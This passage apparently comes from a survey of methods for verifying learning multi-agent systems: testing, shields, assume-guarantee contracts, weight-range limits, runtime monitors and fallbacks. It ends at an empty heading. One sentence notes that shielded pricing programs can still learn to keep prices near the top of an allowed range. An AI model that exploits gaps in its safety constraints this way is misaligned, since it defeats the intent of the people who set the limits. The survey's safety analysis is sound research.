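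The researchers combined DisQ with random testing and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the starting states that produced the lowest rewards. They counted a run as a failure if its reward was as low as the lowest 5% of rewards in ordinary random testing, so ordinary random testing has a failure rate of about 5% by design. The table shows the share of executed tests that failed in four of their 16 comparisons.

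| Task | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, 2 agents | separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents | separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, 2 agents | shared | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

In Speaker Listener, one agent has to guide another to a landmark. The genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures there in 4,444 runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. DisQ helped in most of the comparisons, but it made both kinds of testing worse for three agents with a shared network in Simple Spread, where agents have to cover landmarks without colliding. It made no real difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, a fighting game in which the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation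 in reward.

DisQ also misses failures that develop later in a run. For two agents with separate networks in Simple Spread, 22% of failures began in a state where the disagreement was already above the threshold. In another 60%, it crossed the threshold only during the run, and in 18% it never did. Gross and colleagues suggest monitoring the disagreement throughout each run, but this requires the simulation that DisQ otherwise avoids. When the agents shared one network, the disagreement never crossed the threshold in 74% of failures. Monitoring would not have helped in that case, because successful runs crossed the threshold about as often as failed ones.

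Agents can expect the same reward and still crash. When two robots that each learned to go first meet at the crossing, both expect a reward of 1, so DisQ measures no disagreement. It can detect agents that expect different rewards, but not agents that are equally confident in conflicting conventions.

The method also needs well-trained networks. With partly trained shared networks, random testing with DisQ often found a smaller share of failures than random testing alone, presumably because the estimates were too poor for differences between them to be informative. The method needs access to each agent's estimates, so it cannot be used on agents whose supplier reveals only their actions. Many common training methods do not produce a separate estimate for each agent.

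A low reward is also an imperfect sign of danger. In Simple Spread with two separate networks, the agents collided in 48% of the runs that counted as failures, but also in 22% of the others. An engineer who cares about collisions should count them directly, which DisQ allows.

Tests chosen by DisQ cannot replace the 3,000 random ones. They come from about a tenth of the starting states, and in the Simple Spread example more than three quarters of failures began outside that tenth. If none of 3,000 chosen tests fails, the engineer can bound the failure rate for that tenth but learns nothing about the rest. An engineer can sensibly use DisQ first, to find faults while the team can still be retrained, and then run random tests on the finished team to estimate how often it fails.

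Any later change to the team invalidates much of this work. If the engineer retrains one drone in a team of seven, six of the 21 pairs contain the new policy and need a new check. The other 15 pairs need one too, because their models of the surrounding drones came from episodes with the old policy. The 3,000 clean runs also tested the old team, so the engineer has to start them again from zero.

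## Proving team safety from promises made by each agent

If an engineer could check each drone in a team separately, retraining one drone would require rechecking only that drone. Marzari and colleagues define verification for cooperative teams agent by agent. Each agent i has a policy network fᵢ, a current observation oᵢ and a set of memory contents hᵢ that it could have built up. The team violates the property if, for at least one agent, some possible hᵢ puts the output fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) in the unsafe set Y. They add in their survey that a tool can check the agents independently, and therefore in parallel, "without added conservatism".

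### Testing the definition at the crossing

Choosing Y for the crossing raises the same problem as writing a separate rule for each robot. If Y contains Go, the definition rejects both conventions, although neither leads to a collision. If Y contains no action, the definition accepts two robots that always go. Using a different Y for each robot works only after someone has decided which robot has priority.

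If each agent's action is checked separately, every combination of allowed actions passes. At the crossing, three of the four joint actions are safe, but giving each agent its own list of allowed actions cannot permit exactly those three.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives an example with the same structure. Each of two agents sees only its own bit, which it can leave at 0 or set to 1, and the only unsafe state is when both bits are 1. If a tool counts a value as safe when at least one safe state contains it, both values pass for both agents, and the system can reach (1, 1). Brorholt and colleagues therefore count a value as safe only if every state that contains it is safe. At the crossing, this stricter test allows each robot only the action Wait.

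Checking each agent separately is provably enough under two conditions. First, the team's requirement must split into one requirement per agent, which that agent can judge from its own observations. Second, each agent must be able to meet its own requirement whatever the others do. For example, if warehouse robots have non-overlapping zones, an engineer can rule out collisions between them by checking that each robot stays in its zone. Robots that share a crossing need some form of coordination, which engineers can build into shields.

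### Shields

A shield blocks an agent's unsafe actions during training or use. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and others replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both kinds have to look ahead, because an action can make a crash unavoidable several steps before the crash happens.

Suppose a robot drives along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, up to a maximum of 2 cells per step, and then it moves. If it is right next to the wall at speed 2, it hasn't crashed yet, but it can only slow down to 1 and will hit the wall. The tool that computes the shield therefore removes this state from the set of safe states. If the robot has two free cells in front of it, moving at speed 2 would take it to the removed state, so the shield allows only speeds of 0 and 1. The tool keeps removing states until every state left in the set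 has at least one action that is certain to lead to a state in the set.

A robot that starts in a remaining state and takes only allowed actions can never crash. Brorholt and colleagues point out that this is true of any policy, so the shield also protects an agent that is still learning and acts at random.

### Splitting a shared shield

For a team, a tool can compute one shared shield that allows or forbids joint actions. At the crossing, it would allow the three safe joint actions. But the robots must agree on one of them before they move, which requires instant communication. A shared shield also grows very quickly with the number of agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), an early paper on the subject, reports that its tool could not produce a shared shield for more than two agents on its grid maps.

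The simplest way to split a shared shield is to allow an agent's action only if it is safe whatever the others do. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in a game like the crossing, this rule blocks the team's best joint action even though it is safe, which is the same drawback as worst-case play.

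Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found a way to keep more of the good actions. For each state, their algorithm starts with one safe joint action and then tries to add actions for one agent at a time. It accepts a new action only if every combination that the action makes possible is safe. At the crossing, it might start with both robots waiting. It would then allow A to go, because the only new combination is A going while B waits. It would not allow B to go as well, because both robots could then go at once. A may therefore go or wait, but B has to wait, which Melcer and colleagues call giving one agent "right of way".

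Each agent carries its own copy of the shield, which may have an internal state that depends on what has happened so far. Agents don't see one another's actions, so the algorithm also rejects any action that would leave an agent unable to work out the shield's next state from what it observes.

In tests with two agents on four grid maps, the shared shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions on average, and the split shields allowed 22.07. Agents with split shields never collided and usually earned about as much reward as agents with the shared one. On one map, agents without shields committed about 12 violations per 100 episodes. In a harder task, where the agents had momentum but could not observe speed, unshielded agents averaged 116 violations per 100 episodes from random starting positions, and shielded agents had none.

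The small average loss is slightly misleading because it includes states where the two agents are far apart and can do anything safely. The split shield is stricter when they are close together, which is when coordination matters. Which agent gets right of way depends on the arbitrary order in which the algorithm tries actions, so the algorithm may give A priority even if the team would earn more reward with B going first.

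The method still has to start from a shared shield, which had 71,130 states before simplification for the two agents on the grid. The method also needs all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) set out to remove this restriction in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*.

### Promises made in order

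Brorholt and colleagues avoid the shared shield by letting agents rely on one another's promises. In their main example, ten cars drive in a line. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and each of the other nine has its own agent, which must keep it less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without touching that car. Most of these cars cannot guarantee this alone, because a car hit from behind comes to a standstill and loses control of its distance to the car ahead.

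The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind won't hit it, which the car behind has to ensure anyway. The car at the back has no car behind it, so it needs no assumption. Its shield guarantees that it won't hit the car ahead, the next car's shield relies on that guarantee, and so on up the line. In general, agent 1 must guarantee its requirement φ₁ without help, and each later agent i must guarantee φᵢ on the assumption that φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ hold. If a tool can find a shield for every agent, all the requirements hold at once. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and an agent's contract states what it guarantees as long as its co-players keep their own guarantees.

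At the crossing, B could promise to always wait. B can keep this promise whatever A does, and A can rely on it and go.

Each car's shield depends on only three numbers, the two cars' speeds and the distance between them, so the calculation is fast. For three cars, two of them controlled, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a shared shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, the shared shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200-metre maximum, one shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use copies of it.

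The method also worked for a simulated chemical plant with ten connected storage tanks, where a tank could avoid running empty only if the tanks supplying it did too. Computing the shields took less than a second, even though the agents had 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint actions.

Keeping the cars safe made them drive further apart. Brorholt and colleagues scored each policy by adding up the following distances, with lower scores being better. Their best shielded policy scored 26,435. The best policy from a standard learning method without shields scored 16,854, but its cars did this by driving very close together and risking a crash. Although that method penalised unsafe states, a significant number of its runs were still unsafe at the end of training.

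### Promises that depend on one another

Sometimes there is no suitable order. If the cars drive round a closed ring, every car has another behind it, so no car can make the first promise. Letting every car rely on all the others at once can seem to prove things that are false.

Two robots that always go at the crossing collide at every encounter. Every collision involves both robots, so if B is never in a collision, neither is A, and if A is never in a collision, neither is B. These statements are true whether both robots are safe or neither is, so they do not prove that the robots are safe. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by putting their agents in order.

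The usual fix is to argue one step at a time. Each agent may assume only that its co-players have kept their promises so far, and must keep its own promise for one more step. On the ring, no cars are touching at the start. If no car has hit another up to step t, every car is undamaged and its shield can stop it from hitting the car in front at step t + 1. So no car is hit at that step, and the same argument applies to the next one. With the two robots that always go, the argument correctly fails, because the absence of past collisions doesn't prevent one at the next encounter.

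The use of induction over time to justify circular proofs is much older than multi-agent learning. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites a 1981 paper by Misra and Chandy that used it. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses the same approach for two controllers that each guarantee safety only if the other does.

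### Certifying all the promises at once

Adalat and colleagues build this step-by-step argument into the calculation of the shields:

1. The engineer or a search program proposes one promise for each agent. Together, the promises must imply the safety requirement for the whole team.
2. The tool turns each promise into a monitor, a small state machine that enters a bad state as soon as the agent has irreparably broken the promise. It combines the states of all the monitors with those of the environment.
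3. The tool removes every combined state in which a promise has been broken. It then looks for a list of allowed actions for each agent such that every combination of listed actions is certain to lead to a remaining state. If a state has no such lists, the tool removes it too, and repeats the search until nothing changes.
4. If the starting state remains, the tool certifies the promises, and each agent's list becomes its shield.

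The remaining set of states is called the greatest fixed point because another round of removals would not change it. The calculation makes circular promises safe because it never assumes that a promise will be kept. The team starts in one of the remaining states, and every combination of allowed actions leads to another. No agent has broken a promise in any of these states, so by induction no agent ever breaks one.

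At the crossing, a rule that allows only safe combinations, as in the method of Melcer and colleagues, could give priority to either robot. If B promises always to wait, A has priority. The engineer can therefore use promises to choose a good form of coordination as well as to prove safety.

It is often unclear in advance which promises will lead to the most reward for the team. Adalat and colleagues therefore certify many sets of promises as safe before training. During training, the agents use one set for several episodes at a time, and a selection algorithm favours the sets under which the team has recently earned the most reward. The agents can safely try every set as long as they switch together and only between episodes. If one of the sets allows the best safe policy, the agents can in principle learn it, but Adalat and colleagues do not prove that the selection algorithm will find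 that set.

### Six tasks and fifteen learning methods

Adalat and colleagues tested this on six cooperative tasks with 15 learning methods. Eight methods had no shields, five had ordinary shields and two used certified promises. Each run lasted a million steps, and they used three random seeds. The last column of the table shows whether the team's requirement has an ordinary separate shield, meaning one that is safe whatever the other agents do.

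| Task | Sets of promises tried | Sets certified | Ordinary separate shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in a line | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Collecting food together | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Connecting routes on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| Warehouse queue | 1,369 | 16 | no |
| Doors with pressure plates | 2 | 1 | no |

Where ordinary separate shields existed, agents with certified promises received more reward than agents using those shields, and their reward was close to that of a single shielded learner controlling all the agents. Training took no longer than with ordinary shields, not counting the time to build the library.

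The task with doors shows most clearly what a promise adds. Two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until someone reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. If the runner's shield has to guarantee this whatever the other agents do, it must keep the runner out of the doorways permanently, because the holders could step off their plates and close the runner's way back. Once the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let the runner through.

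However, this task does not need circular promises. The holders can stay in place whatever the runner does, so they could promise first and the runner could rely on that promise, as in the method of Brorholt and colleagues. None of the 15 learning methods used ordered promises, so the experiments do not show how much the circular proof adds over an ordered one.

The teams also had only two or three agents, probably because the calculation covers the joint state of the whole team and all the monitors. Brorholt and colleagues instead compute each shield from one agent's observations. Both groups tested cars in a line, but Adalat and colleagues controlled two cars with speeds from 0 to 2, while Brorholt and colleagues controlled nine with speeds from −10 to 20. Circular promises cover more situations than ordered ones, but they bring back rapid growth in the number of joint states.

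The search for promises was only partly automatic. The program built its 12,001 candidates by combining statements that the researchers had written for each task, such as "this agent respects the other agent's reserved route", and those statements already contained much of the coordination. No library contained more than two sets stricter than the team's requirement, so the selection algorithm probably had few truly different arrangements to choose from.

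### Agents that see too little

An agent can use its shield without communication only if it can work out its own list of allowed actions from what it has observed. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied shields for agents that see very little. Each agent's shield tracks every situation that fits the agent's observations so far and allows only actions that are safe in all of them, so the shield fails if no such action exists.

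They tested this with robots that had to reach their targets on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. The robots chose at random among the actions their shields allowed. The table shows the results for the least restrictive shield.

| Robots | How far each robot sees | All targets reached | Shield failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | nothing | 29.5% | 32.5% |
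| 3 | 2 cells | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Shielded robots never collided, while unshielded robots collided in 73% of runs with two robots and 97% with three. But when a shield fails, a real robot still has to do something, and the proof no longer covers what it does. A more conservative shield never failed, but it mostly kept the robots in place, and they reached their targets in at most 5.5% of these runs.

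A sequence of positions agreed in advance can make up for missing information. In another example, Yang and Yoshida wrote down a sequence that takes two robots to their targets without a collision, and derived shields from it. Although the robots saw nothing, the model checker PRISM calculated that the probabilities of a collision and of a shield failure were both zero, whatever policies the robots followed.

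### Promises with success probabilities

Shields guarantee that certain things never happen, but not that the team finishes its task. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies contracts to task completion. It divides a team's task into steps and gives each step a contract with a time limit and a minimum probability of finishing within it. An agent must achieve this probability even from the worst situation in which the step could begin.

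An engineer can therefore combine the contracts. If six steps follow one another and each succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the team completes all six with probability at least 0.99⁶, or about 94%. The engineer can also replace the agent responsible for a step with any other agent that meets the same contract, without changing or retraining the rest of the team.

Klukas and Neary illustrate this with a maze in which a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess. The pieces stand on pressure plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne. After 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded at its first step, pressing a yellow plate, in only 1% of tests. The training algorithm switched to another route through the maze and reassigned some of that route's steps to the knight. At the end of training, the estimated success rates for the six steps listed for this route were between 98%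 and 100%, and their product was about 96%.

These rates are estimates rather than proofs, as Klukas and Neary acknowledge. Each comes from 128 test episodes with sampled starting situations, so it doesn't bound the failure rate from the worst starting situation. Even 128 successes out of 128 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the average failure rate is below about 2.3%. If each of six steps had that failure rate, all six would succeed only 87% of the time.

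In three other tasks, all five teams trained for each task succeeded in every final test. Each team had 50 tests, so its failure rate is below about 6%, again with 95% confidence. The comparison methods took 7 to 11 times as long to train, but they used neural networks while Klukas and Neary used tables, so the contracts may not explain the difference.

The contracts combine easily partly because the method removes most of the interaction between agents. The team works on one step at a time, and Klukas and Neary assume that agents not involved in that step can idle without getting in the way. In the maze, several pieces can share a cell, so they cannot collide. The assumption does not hold for two robots that approach a real crossing at the same time.

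### Why a limit on actions survives learning

Like the proof for the interlock at the crossing, the proofs about shields cover every policy that chooses among the allowed actions, even one that changes after each step. A's earlier certificate no longer applied once B retrained and began to go more often, but retraining can't make B go when its shield forbids it. The engineer doesn't have to predict how B learns, measure how strongly it reacts to A, or repeat the proof after an update.

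This makes shields one of the few methods that can give a useful guarantee for agents that keep learning. They can also work for unfamiliar partners if all the shields come from the same certified set of promises. The robots' policies may then come from different training runs, because the proof does not assume that the robots trained together.

The success probabilities in the contracts of Klukas and Neary lack this advantage, because each one describes a particular trained policy and further training could lower it. The engineer would have to test the retrained agent again, but not the others.

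A limit on actions also protects only against the dangers the engineer wrote into the safety requirement. For example, if a shield keeps prices within an allowed range, pricing programs can still learn to keep them near the top.

### What the engineer has to supply

All the shields described here depend on a finite model that includes every relevant outcome of every joint action. The model doesn't need exact probabilities, because the proofs only use which outcomes are possible, but a single missing outcome can make a proof worthless. This is a risk even for simple tasks. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their small simulated environments that had subtle but serious errors before they had accurate ones. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, presents a way to learn shields when engineers have neither a model nor a safety requirement,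 but someone then has to check the learned shield as well.

People also have to supply the promises, or at least the vocabulary for them. Brorholt and colleagues wrote their promises by hand and call finding them "an art", although the natural choices worked in both of their examples. If nobody thinks of the right promise, the team may be safe but unable to do its job, as with the runner who can never enter a doorway.

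The most demanding condition is that co-players must keep their promises, because a robot that relies on its partner is more exposed than one that does not. If A always goes because B has promised to wait, and a faulty shield lets B go in 1% of encounters, the risk of at least one collision over ten encounters is 9.6%. If A did not rely on B, it would avoid these collisions by waiting, but it would make no progress.

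Robots can also collide when every shield works, if their manufacturers have certified opposite conventions. The manufacturers must therefore agree on one set of promises, and each needs some assurance that the other has installed it. Pedestrians and human drivers have no shields, so a robot that shares the road with them cannot rely on such promises from them.

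## What a verification framework for interacting learners has to provide

Pedestrians don't guarantee how they will behave, and a robot that does may break its guarantee if its shield is faulty. An engineer who certifies a learner therefore has to specify what the proof assumes about co-players' behaviour, how long that assumption stays valid, and what the learner should do if it fails.

### A property of the team and the co-players it covers

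The property has to describe what the agents do together, because a team can fail even when each agent passes its own test, as in the door task of Altmann and colleagues. A requirement such as "both robots choose 'go' in at most 1% of encounters" avoids this problem because it applies to pairs of actions.

The engineer then has to define the admissible policies for the co-players, those the proof covers. Choosing the most likely model of a co-player is not enough. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that Bayesian methods, which update the probability of each candidate model after every observation, rank the candidates without showing that any of them is correct. Suppose an engineer considers only two models of robot B, in which it goes either 1% or 60% of the time. If B actually goes 10% of the time, the method will come to assign almost all the probability to the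 1% model. It is safer to certify a range of policies, such as every policy under which B goes with probability at most 0.02 whatever has happened before.

This range must also allow for B's response to A. If B stays below 0.02 only while A goes half the time, the certificate must include that condition. Without that condition, the engineer needs either a limit on how strongly B reacts to A, as in the margin updates, or a limit that B obeys whatever it learns from A.

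### Memory and private observations

A co-player's memory is a hidden part of the state. An engineer can cover every possible memory, but Marzari and colleagues explain that standard methods for bounding memory contents also include contents that no real history could produce. The verification tool may then report a danger that cannot occur.

The engineer can instead set a tolerance for what the model leaves out. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces an agent's full history with a short list of facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected folder. It assumes that the rest of the history changes the probabilities of the next state by at most η in total. Over T steps, the omitted history then adds at most Tη/2 to the probability of harm.

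With 20 steps and η = 0.01, the addition is 10 percentage points. This is the earlier bound Hε, with the total variation ε written as η/2. Such a tolerance therefore works for long tasks only if the summary leaves out almost nothing that matters.

### Combining proofs and their errors

Local proofs combine easily when every guarantee is certain to hold, as with shields. If guarantees can fail, the engineer also has to account for those failures. *ScenicProver* (2025) counts a run as satisfying a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If a robot satisfies its contract in 99% of runs and its partner breaks the assumption in 4%, the robot's guarantee may fail in up to 5% of runs, the 1% that violate the contract plus the 4% in which the assumption fails.

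*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of each agent's possible histories that leads to unwanted behaviour, and uses the largest share as the team's figure. This can understate the team's failure rate, because the agents' failure rates can add up.

Statistical errors also add up when an engineer recertifies a team after every update. One remedy is to set a total error budget of, say, 5% and give the j-th certificate a share of 5%/(j(j + 1)). The shares are then 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, which never add up to more than 5%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a similar shrinking schedule for AI agents that modify themselves. But later updates need more evidence because their shares are smaller.

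### How far policies may change before a proof lapses

When one of a proof's assumptions fails, the guarantee may still hold, but in Sengupta's words it "simply ceases to be certified". An engineer needs to know how much the agents can learn before this happens.

Limits on action probabilities are hard to enforce on a neural network because training changes its weights. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) therefore calculate a safe range for each weight. They list every state in which some action is unsafe, along with the safe actions in that state. They then use bound propagation to find weight ranges within which every network prefers a safe action in all the listed states. After each training step, they move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of that range.

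They test the preference by requiring the safe actions to have a combined probability above k/(k + 1), where k is the number of safe actions. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions share less than 1/3, so the most likely action must be safe.

In one experiment, agents learned to avoid holes on one map of a frozen lake, then learned a second map. After ordinary retraining, they were safe on the first map in only 10% of episodes on average. Agents retrained within the weight limits were always safe there and learned the second map equally well. The method covers a single agent that always takes its most likely action in an environment with finitely many states.

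With several agents, which actions are unsafe would depend on what the other agents might do. At the crossing, Go is dangerous for B only if A might go. Once the engineers have given A priority, they could label Go as unsafe for B in every shared encounter, and the weight limits would then keep B waiting no matter how long it trained.

If an update falls outside the certified limits, the engineer has to verify again. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) proposes storing intermediate proof results with the network to guide retraining and let a third party check the proof quickly. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) avoids dead ends found in earlier searches and runs up to 1.9 times faster, but only for related questions about the same network. Even if the same speedup applied to retrained networks, a six-hour check would take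 more than three hours.

### Noticing that an assumption has failed

If A goes half the time and the collision risk must not exceed 1% per encounter, B's probability of going must be at most 2%. The simplest estimate of this probability is the share of recent encounters in which B went, so 6 out of 20 gives an estimate of 30%. But an engineer who applies an ordinary 5% significance test after every encounter will eventually get a false alarm even if B respects the limit, because every test adds another chance of error.

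Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, avoid this problem with a method that works like a series of bets. They use it to check barrier certificates, which give each state a danger score that must not rise on average. The same method works for B's rate. The evidence against B starts at 1, and after each encounter the monitor multiplies it by

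1 + λ(x − 0.02),

where x is 1 if B went and 0 if it waited, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor must choose λ before the encounter. If B's probability of going is at most 0.02, the factor averages at most 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the evidence ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. A monitor that raises the alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

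If B's rate jumps to 0.3, the best bet is λ ≈ 14.3. The evidence is then multiplied by 15 when B goes and by 0.71 when it waits. If B goes, waits and goes again, the evidence reaches 161 and the monitor raises the alarm. The table shows roughly how long the alarm takes on average for breaches of different sizes, if the monitor always uses the best bet.

| B's actual rate | Collision risk per encounter | Encounters before the alarm | Collisions before the alarm |
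|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 1.1% | 47,000 | 500 |
| 0.03 | 1.5% | 2,100 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 60 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 10 | 1.5 |

A real monitor will usually be slower because B's new rate is unknown. If it keeps using the best bet for a rate of 0.3 when B's rate is only 0.03, its evidence tends to shrink and it will probably never raise the alarm. Cao and colleagues therefore adjust the bet as data arrive. They also tested their method on a robot policy that uses vision and language, where combining the monitors with a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

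Their danger score can rise before an accident happens. At the crossing there is no such warning, because the monitor can detect a change in B only when B goes, and in half of those encounters A goes too. The robots will therefore usually have collided at least once before the alarm.

For co-players with more complicated behaviour, *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) compares observed actions with actions drawn from a model of the co-player. The model's action probabilities can depend on the interaction history. However, the test is passive, so it checks the model only in situations that arise. If one agent never changes its policy, observation cannot show how the other would respond to a change. More generally, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that engineers cannot directly monitor every property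 they have verified.

It also helps to know which agent broke the agreement. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) distinguishes a failed assumption from a violated guarantee. If B goes too often, A's assumption has failed. If A starts going 70% of the time, A has violated its own guarantee, and retraining B would not fix the cause.

### Choosing a fallback

After an alarm, A needs a policy that is safe without the failed assumption. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest a maximin strategy, which has the best worst-case result. At the crossing, A has to judge the worst case by safety rather than reward, and therefore wait, because the strategy with the highest guaranteed reward still has A go one time in 12.

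B may learn to go more often while A waits, so the engineers have to agree on a new rule or certify the pair again before A returns to its old policy.

The switch to the fallback must be safe too, since a robot that is already in the crossing cannot safely wait there. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an update can disrupt a monitor's calibration or make a policy incompatible with its safety filter. It recommends testing the updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback.

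### A complete certificate for the crossing

The following certificate covers a robot A that has stopped learning and a robot B that continues to learn.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Property | Both robots go with probability at most 1% in each encounter |
| A's policy | A goes with probability 0.5 |
| B's admissible policies | B's probability of going is at most 0.01 at first and rises by at most 0.002 per update |
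| B's response to A | B may respond in any way that respects these limits |
| Memory and observations | The limits apply after every history, and the robots make their choices independently |
| Rule for combining | Multiply the two probabilities of going |
| Confidence | Exact if the engineer has B's program and a proof of its update limit |
| Expiry | After five updates to B |
| Monitor | Tests whether B's probability of going exceeds 0.02, with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm |
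| Fallback | A waits from the next encounter onwards |

After k updates, B's probability of going is at most 0.01 + 0.002k, so the collision risk is at most half of that, or 0.005 + 0.001k. This bound reaches 1% at k = 5. A sixth update could raise the risk to 1.1%, so the certificate expires at that update. The monitor could not replace this expiry rule, because it would need about 47,000 encounters to detect that B's probability of going had reached 0.022. Its purpose is to detect sudden jumps that the update limit should have prevented.

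The multiplication is valid only if the robots choose independently. If both react to the same passing lorry, for example, A might go whenever B does. The collision risk could then be as high as B's rate of 2%, even though each robot stays within its individual limit.

If the engineer has to measure B's initial rate, 300 encounters in which B never goes would show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. The certificate would then have to state this confidence level, and B's policy must not change during the measurement.

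Even a valid certificate may permit too many accidents. If B updates once every 100 encounters, the certificate lasts for 600 encounters, during which the robots could collide 4.5 times on average without violating it. For a busy crossing, the engineer should set a limit on collisions for a whole day or mission.

A safety certificate can stay valid after any number of updates to either robot if it rests on a binding right-of-way rule. If a shield makes B wait whenever A is at the crossing, the collision risk is zero whatever the robots learn. A can go every time, and the team earns the full reward of 1. Monitoring is also simpler because a single Go by B while A is at the crossing shows that the shield has failed, although that Go causes a collision if A always goes. The certificate still requires a working shield and sensors that reliably detect the other robot.

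### Proposals for combined frameworks

In February 2026, Delgrange proposed a framework in which an agent learns a model of its world that a verifier can check as learning continues. The agent would also estimate how much the model differs from reality, and its certificate would cover both the property being verified and the quality of the model. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject an update or have the agent collect more data.

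A delivery robot might find a shortcut through a warehouse that its model predicts is safe only because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had enough data. One way to decide on policy updates is to keep every world model that fits the data and accept a new policy only if it improves on the current one in all of them. In unfamiliar situations, a language model would write candidate models for a model checker such as PRISM to check.

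This is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that repeated verification could become a bottleneck. With co-players, an update to A may make B behave in a way that appears in none of the old data, so A's set of plausible models may not include B's new behaviour. The framework would need an explicit limit on B's response to the update.

Baheri and Wei built a narrower system for agents that use software tools. Engineers list the possible results of each type of action, and the method estimates their probabilities from logs. It then certifies the worst-case risk over all probabilities that fit the logs and all agents that use only permitted actions. The certificate therefore remains valid when someone replaces the language model behind the agent. In tests, seven controllers, six of them based on language models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

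However, the logs have to be large. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with two possible results, and the engineer wants 95% confidence overall. After 1,000 harmless uses of an action, the method still cannot rule out a chance of harm as high as 6.4%. Getting this below 1% takes about 41,000 harmless uses. Baheri and Wei also exclude environments that adapt to the agent, so the certificate does not cover a co-player that learns from the agent.

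Sengupta's system lets an agent change small parts of itself around a fixed language model, and uses statistical tests to decide which changes to accept. On 52 programming problems, the full system solved four more than a control version with one model and five more with another. But each result comes from a single run, and the live tests left out the component that approves changes to the agent's instructions and tools because it was too slow. Sengupta also conjectures, but has not proved, that the original guarantees still hold when an agent generates its own training data.

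### Which methods meet which requirements

The table rates the most capable version of each family of methods.

| Requirement | Frozen-team checks | Worst-case games | Equilibrium checks | Margin updates | Shields with promises | Certified weight ranges | Runtime monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property of joint behaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Explicit set of co-player policies | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | partly |
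| Co-players' response to the agent | no | yes | partly | yes | yes | no | no |
| Memory and private observations | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Rule for combining local proofs | partly | no | no | partly | yes | no | no |
| Limit on policy change | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stated confidence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Monitor for broken assumptions | no | no | no | partly | no | no | yes |
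| Fallback | no | no | no | yes | partly | no | partly |

Worst-case games and shields get a "yes" for policy change because their proofs hold for every policy that uses only the allowed actions. Runtime monitors get only a "partly" for confidence because they limit false alarms but not missed breaches.

Shields with promises and margin updates meet the most requirements. An engineer could add to a shielded team a monitor that detects broken promises and a fallback that does not rely on promises. Memory and private observations would still be a problem, since a shield can run out of safe actions when its agent sees too little. Shields also would not prove that the team completes its task. Klukas and Neary have contracts for this, but they leave concurrent contracts to future work.

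### Designing systems that are easier to verify

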